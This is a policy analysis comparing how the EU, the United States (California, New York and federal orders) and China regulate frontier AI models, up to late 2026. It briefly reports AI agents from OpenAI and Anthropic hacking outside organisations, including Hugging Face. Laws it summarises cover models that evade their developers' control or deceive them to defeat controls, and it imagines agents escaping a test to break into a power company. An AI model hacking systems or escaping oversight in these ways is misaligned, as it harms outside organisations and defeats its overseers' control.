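By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include Meta or any major Chinese developer. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that Meta declined to sign and that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

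A company has the same duties under Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, whereas a non-signatory must show the Commission that it has its own adequate means of complying. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, as its own text states. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

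Signing also has a drawback for a company, which has to hand over its unredacted safety framework. Officials can then check its conduct against that framework. This may explain some of the reluctance to sign. It may also explain why signing is useful to everyone else, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

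The Code is meant to be temporary. In EU law, the strongest proof of compliance is following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, so the Commission has to show that the company doesn't. Following the Code doesn't create this presumption.

A harmonised standard for frontier models is unlikely soon. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, February 2026) noted that the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, was working mainly on high-risk uses of AI and hoped to publish by late 2026. Even when finished, those standards would leave the frontier duties to the Code, although the Code lets developers rely on international standards where they fit.

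The Code repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art" rather than setting fixed specifications. The EU therefore does not have to rewrite the rules each time someone invents a better test. However, nobody can say exactly what the rules require at any given time, and the leading developers help determine what counts as good enough because they do much of the relevant research.

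### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. *Article 88* gives these powers to the Commission alone, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones that might interpret the same text differently. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

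The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical talks with developers. If talks fail, *Article 91* lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, after their agents had hacked outside organisations. In early December, according to the article, it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations were possible within weeks. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its developer through a channel the Commission opened on 31 July 2026.

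Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so when the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the weights and the source code. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which stops the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them.

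The usefulness of the Commission's power to test models depends on who does the testing. Christoph warns that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, and the Commission can't simply bring in experts from the industry, because it must look at any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the law. This is the closest the Act comes to Bengio's off-switch. It could work quite well within Europe for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights have been published.

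*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or raise the fine.

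For a large developer, a 3% fine may be worth paying to release a valuable model some months early. Losing European customers would cost more, so the power to block sales is probably the better deterrent. It is also harder to use, because hospitals and businesses that depend on a model would suffer along with its developer.

### Developers outside Europe

The Act also binds foreign developers that sell in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there to deal with the Commission. A company can't avoid the rules by selling only a finished product. If it builds its own model into a chatbot and offers it to Europeans, the model counts as being on the market, as the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

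The Act is much less clear about models that are never released. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that a developer's duties begin before release. But a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research. A developer that kept its most capable model to itself and used it to design the next one could argue that it had placed nothing on the European market.

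### Do European rules become world rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad without a treaty. A company that wants European customers may apply European rules everywhere, because running two systems costs more than running one. Microsoft did this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers around the world. After companies adopt the rules, foreign legislators may copy them.

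Whether the Brussels effect extends to frontier AI depends on which duties a company can confine to Europe. Testing and security would be hard to confine, because the developer has one set of weights to protect, and it also learns something about the model it sells in Brazil when it runs a biological risk test for the AI Office. Reports are easy to confine, because the AI Office receives the developer's justification for release, but a Canadian regulator receives it only if Canadian law requires it or the company volunteers it. A recall order also applies only within the EU. Even a complete Brussels effect would therefore spread developers' testing and security practices but would not give regulators elsewhere the AI Office's information or powers.

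Some evidence suggests that the Code's practices are spreading. In August 2025, METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework, based mainly on the Code, for any developer to use. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used the Code's measures to assess American and Chinese companies, including some that had never signed it. In its comparison, xAI's framework is dated August 2025 and Google DeepMind's September, shortly after the Code appeared.

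The timing is weak evidence, however, because the versions from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same comparison date from April and May 2025, before the Code was finished, and Anthropic had published its first framework in 2023. American companies invented the safety framework, and the Code's drafters adopted it and made it stricter. Companies would probably do much of what the Code sets out even if the EU had never written it. A better test would be whether developers adopted a practice for Europe that they disliked, such as unrestricted access for outside testers, and then kept it everywhere.

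Companies have also kept products out of the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, two months after most of the world, because the Irish data protection authority wanted more information. In 2024 Apple held back its iPhone AI features from the EU and blamed EU competition rules for digital platforms. The same year Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

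We can't learn much from these cases about the frontier rules, which did not yet apply. Google's and Apple's reasons concerned other laws, and a company lobbying against regulation has an interest in blaming it for a delay. But Meta's decision shows how withholding a product can defeat the purpose of a safety rule. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use them, while people elsewhere could download the weights. If those models had been dangerous, Europeans would still have been exposed to the risk without being allowed to use the models.

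Christoph expects European rules to spread more through documentation than through prohibitions. If the AI Office required a standard summary of every evaluation, covering the version tested, the testers' access and their methods, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and decide whether to repeat the test. Developers would then have a reason to prepare one package for all regulators. The proposal is sensible, and countries would give up little by accepting it, because each could still set its own level of acceptable risk. He concedes that it should work best in countries that import AI, since those with their own AI industries may prefer domestic systems. The United States and China therefore have the least reason to adopt the European system.

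## The United States: state statutes, voluntary federal testing and export controls

American companies make most of the world's frontier models, but Congress has not passed a law to regulate them. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The federal government relies on voluntary reviews and a pledge from the companies. In June 2026 it also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, a tougher measure than any the European Union has yet taken under its AI Act.

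### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers could therefore train an extremely dangerous model and avoid most of these duties.

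California's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. California's law is clearer about internal use than the EU's, which leaves room to argue that a model kept inside the company is exempt.

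The company chooses its own risk thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law in effect holds it to its current commitments.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

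- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The requirement about human oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack doesn't fit the second category, however much damage it does. The EU's Code would treat it as a large-scale cyberattack whether or not people were directing the model. California's definition also omits the manipulation of large populations, which the Code requires developers to assess.

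Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents that qualify involve actual casualties. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer whose most capable model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report it if no one was hurt. One useful exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

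The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees may report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law classes as large, and negligible for the leading developers. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as foundational but limited, and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure is probably not adequate, since California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release, but it is useful to regulators in other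 countries, who can read what California makes developers publish.

### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original version imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

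New York's original RAISE Act bill applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model and replaces much of the rest with California's text. The rewrite also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Harmonisation made things easier for developers in this case, but it did so by weakening New York's stricter bill to the level of California's law.

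Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has no special whistleblower protection for AI workers, who rely on the state's general labour law. Under the agreement Hochul announced in December 2025, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Department of Financial Services, which already supervises New York's banks and insurers, will enforce the act and can write detailed rules under it. Developers must also file disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department's rulemaking power will let it tighten New York's requirements without a new statute, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. The two states' requirements could therefore diverge within a few years even if neither law is amended.

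### How SB 53 connects to other rules

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The statute doesn't name any standard or oblige a company to adopt one, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If OpenAI promised in its framework to test for biological risk according to an ISO standard and then skipped half the procedure, the Attorney General could sue. A voluntary international standard can therefore become enforceable in California once a developer promises to follow it. The weakness is that a company's lawyers will prefer to make the promise vague.

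Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, and it meets California's reporting requirements for as long as it does. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that breaks the federal requirements also violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on a company that chose this option.

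This is close to mutual recognition, except that it works in one direction and only within the United States. Even a thorough report to the EU's AI Office doesn't meet California's requirements. The legislature could change that by letting the California office designate foreign laws as well. This would need no treaty, because California would only be deciding what satisfies its own statute. Such an amendment may be the easiest step towards harmonisation that any American legislature could take.

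California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and federal law. This gives the state a regular chance to bring its definitions closer to those of other jurisdictions, though the legislature can ignore the advice.

### Whether Washington can override the states

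Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called pre-emption. President Trump wants a single national rule for AI, and in December 2025 he signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

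An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law. At the end of September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and its earlier attempts at pre-emption as unsuccessful. SB 53 therefore remains enforceable, and California has since used state law to sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

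A national law could help foreign governments by giving them one American authority to deal with. But if Congress removed the state rules without comparable replacements, other countries would lose the most dependable public source of information about how American developers manage risk.

### Thirty days for the government

The administration had planned to sign an order on frontier models in May 2026, but Trump withdrew it hours before the ceremony because it might slow American companies in their competition with China. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, an adviser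 to Trump, with securing the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process in which agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

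The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could be very good at designing biological viruses and not qualify because it was mediocre at hacking. The order also doesn't set out what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could consider it when writing its own rules. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework.

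### The June withdrawal and the argument over licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the newly launched Claude Fable 5. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

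OpenAI had meanwhile come under similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the result is a licensing system in practice. A developer that knows the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" review. The government describes its policy differently. The June order expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and the administration promises in the opening section not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,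 reported that after the September meeting with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them.

In the government's defence, an article in the legal forum Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without authority from Congress, which the order does not claim, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. But export controls already have a statutory basis, so the government could act against Anthropic without a licensing law.

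Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, but the pressure on developers is real, and they would in some ways be better off with a formal licensing system. Licence applicants usually know the criteria, receive reasons for a refusal and can appeal. Under the current arrangement, the main benchmark is secret, and Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual court review.

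Some in the government and Congress would prefer an explicit requirement. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to another article in Just Security. Roll Call (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but wanted to go further. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would make reporting and monitoring mandatory under an evaluation programme at the Energy Department.

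### A new name and a joint commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This creates a practical problem for treaty drafters. Bengio and others have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which they mean AI far beyond human ability. In official American usage, a ban on "super intelligence" could now mean a ban on AI in general.

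The same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. A company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees fixes.

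Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a fair argument for using the developers' expertise but a poor one for letting them supervise themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the document only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text mentions possible future laws or regulations. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, was more positive. It welcomed the commitment as in many ways a step forward, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

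Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team is of limited use if managers can ignore it. The independent directors are supposed to prevent that, but they still answer to the company.

The companies have since agreed dates with a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

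| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

These dates make the pledge easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the pledge sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and each company sets its own internal standards, so the six audits could each measure something different. Meta's signature is notable because the company declined to sign the EU's Code. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the pledge.

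### The case for American leadership

The need for secrecy is Washington's best argument for running frontier oversight itself. To judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, testers need to know about attack methods and software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret. The NSA can build a benchmark from that knowledge, but it can't safely share the benchmark with dozens of foreign regulators. Each regulator that receives a model's weights also becomes another target for thieves. The EU's rules allow its officials to request weights and source code, so American officials have some reason to ask how well Brussels would protect them.

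A national authority can also act faster. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within days of a launch, while in early December the European Commission was still considering information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that began in July. An international body with many members would probably be even slower.

Many Americans also distrust foreign regulators' motives. A European official who delays an American model may help a French competitor, and American voters can't remove that official. Stratfor warned that even Washington's restrictions could slow American companies and let Chinese rivals win. Foreign restrictions could do the same damage without any American official's agreement.

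These are good reasons for American agencies to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for other countries to accept an American decision about how much risk is tolerable. Suspicion of commercial motives is also mutual, because the United States has more to gain than anyone else from the sale of American models.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, also objects to concentrated regulatory power as such. It warns that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for later administrations. It prefers voluntary tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to the center before release since 2024. The June withdrawal shows that the think tank's worry is justified, but also that the danger exists without a licensing law.

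### Three plans from the industry

By mid-July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They would also have one new body write the standards, certify the developers that meet them and limit the use of any model it judges too dangerous. Each wants the United States to lead, rather than leave regulation to a patchwork of state laws or rival national rules.

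Amodei, Altman and Hassabis disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release. This would in effect be a licensing system, very close to what Bengio asked for in 2023. Altman and Hassabis would divide power between the government and the new body differently.

The disagreement matters abroad because how far foreign regulators can rely on a certificate depends on the kind of body that issues it. If a federal agency approved a model under a statute, another country could recognise the approval much as Canada recognises a Japanese aircraft certificate. A certificate from an industry-run organisation would be closer to an audit report. A foreign regulator could still use it, but would need to know who paid for the tests and whether the organisation had ever refused to certify a model.

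All three companies would also be among the first the new body regulated. They have the staff to comply with rules that smaller rivals might struggle to meet, and would have a large say in writing those rules. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that pre-release testing is feasible than that the United States should control it.

### What other governments can rely on

A foreign regulator can read the frameworks and release reports that SB 53 requires and give them some weight, because California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for making materially false statements or breaking its own framework. However, companies may redact trade secrets and details that affect security, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary of those reports.

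The federal review offers much less. A foreign government can't tell from public sources which models the NSA has designated, what the tests found or whether a developer took part at all. Even if it learns that a model was reviewed, it can't infer that the model is safe, because the benchmark covers only hacking and the developer can decline to act on the result. The June order also creates no enforceable rights, so no one can go to court to make the government carry out the review properly.

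Any president can also revoke the order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign regulator that had closed its own testing programme and relied on the American reports would have had to start again. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a treaty that needs the Senate's consent is harder to conclude than a statute is to pass.

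American export controls can cut foreign governments off from models they depend on. A hospital or cyber-defence agency in an allied country that had adopted Anthropic's newest models in June would have lost access to them within days. The administration also blocked Britain's safety institute from getting early access to American models until October. Both episodes give even close allies a reason to keep some testing capacity and an alternative supplier.

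Other governments can still ask companies directly for evidence. A country could require any developer that sells there to hand over its SB 53 framework, its unredacted risk assessments and the report of the auditor it hires under the Joint Commitment. The developer would already have most of these documents, so the extra cost would be small. The US government might object to companies transferring classified findings, but would have much less reason to object to the rest.

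## China's rules and its talks with the United States

China comes closer than the European Union or the United States to licensing AI before release. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and register it with the government. But the assessment mainly covers the chatbot's output, and the Chinese documents that discuss weapons and loss of control are mostly guidance.

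### What Chinese law requires

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which have covered services offered to the public in China since August 2023. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. Providers must also keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Officials can ask how a company trained its model and can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

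Other Chinese documents vary a good deal in legal force:

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Assessment and registration; control of content |
| Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (2025) | Binding | Visible labels, and hidden markers in files |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (technical document 2024, national standard 2025) | Voluntary in form, but companies follow it when they register | Checks on training data and on the model's answers |
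| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Guidance | Attention to a wide range of risks, including loss of control |

Under the 2024 technical document, a company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a 1,000-question test and still pass. That standard may be adequate for offensive content, but it would be useless for biological weapons, where one correct set of instructions could be enough. The document tells providers to watch for such long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

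The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Its second version warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The framework is not legally binding.

The Interim Measures also don't apply to a model that a developer uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad. Registration does little to reduce the risk from published weights, because users can remove the safeguards that helped a model pass.

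On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. Their effect would depend largely on whether China issues them as mandatory national standards (marked GB) or recommended ones (GB/T). The timing is also somewhat uncertain, because the State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

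### Two reports from the World Internet Conference

Chinese experts have gone further than Chinese law in two reports for the World Internet Conference, which they wrote with foreign advice. The first, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), is by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They also led the second, a November 2026 report on frontier AI, with Qiao Qian of Renmin University. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as the British Standards Institution and two researchers from SaferAI, which works on quantifying AI risk. Chinese institutions supplied the writing group, and the report does not represent any government's position.

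The 2026 report divides frontier risks into misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. These categories are broader than the compulsory list in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not include effects on jobs or education. Under catastrophic risks, the World Internet Conference mainly includes loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It considers misuse, false information and damage to critical systems more pressing because they already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood.

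Its advice on catastrophic risks nevertheless resembles the EU's approach. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the means to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. The report gives no numbers, whereas the EU and California both set a compute threshold and California also specifies a number of casualties. A Chinese and a European regulator could therefore both follow the advice and still disagree about which models it covers.

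The report also recommends that countries make their safety evaluations comparable, check whether developers keep their commitments, respond to incidents together, coordinate rules for agents and open models, and help poorer countries build expertise. Comparable evaluations look easiest, because each country could still judge the risk for itself.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a more political argument for a global framework centred on the United Nations. They complain that some countries pursue strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", which leaves less room for cooperation. Many American officials regard the same controls as a safety measure, so negotiations about AI risk could easily turn into a dispute over chip exports.

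### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping described it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

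The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Signing may not be the last step, since Russia's government formally accepted the agreement only in November (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

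The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and the agreement invokes the UN Charter. However, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the Chinese magazine Caixin sees the organisation as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Such a push would be hard to reconcile with the UN-centred framework that the World Internet Conference recommended eight months earlier.

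WAICO could become a rival in standard-setting. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions, along with making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI. Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) explains that each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. With July's 37 signatories as members, that majority would be 25 votes. The United States has little reason to join, because the other members could outvote it from the start.

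A WAICO vote in Shanghai wouldn't bind OpenAI, and its members other than China have few frontier developers. The organisation's standards are more likely to spread through the use of Chinese models. If an Ethiopian ministry builds its services on a free Chinese model that comes with test results in WAICO's format, it will probably ask other suppliers for the same format. The 5,000 AI training places that Xi promised developing countries over five years could also help the standards spread.

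Sytnik asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into a technological one or only widen China's influence. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, is more hopeful. He advises a ministry in Brazil, a founder of WAICO, and contrasts the organisation with American governance that has "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". He also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a Washington-led forum that would set global standards and make access to the technology depend on following them. If both bodies went ahead, countries in between might have to meet two sets of standards.

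WAICO is also of limited use for severe risks because it covers only civilian uses, and neither its stated purposes nor its main functions mention inspecting members' laboratories. If China and the United States want information about each other's most dangerous models, they will have to arrange it between themselves.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In 2026, the United States and China began to discuss guardrails for the most advanced AI models. In May, as the two countries' leaders met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep these models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because of America's lead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

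In September, Xi spent three days at the White House, where AI was again on the agenda (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). Afterwards, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

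In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in their written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but American diplomats would have no text to cite if a Chinese general ignored it.

The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a power company's computers in Chengdu. Chinese officials could mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message identifying the agents and explaining how to block them would help, and the officials could check it against their own logs.

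A channel between the two governments is useful only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, a leaders' agreement "produces a channel rather than a process". It adds that the United States replaces many of its senior officials whenever the administration changes.

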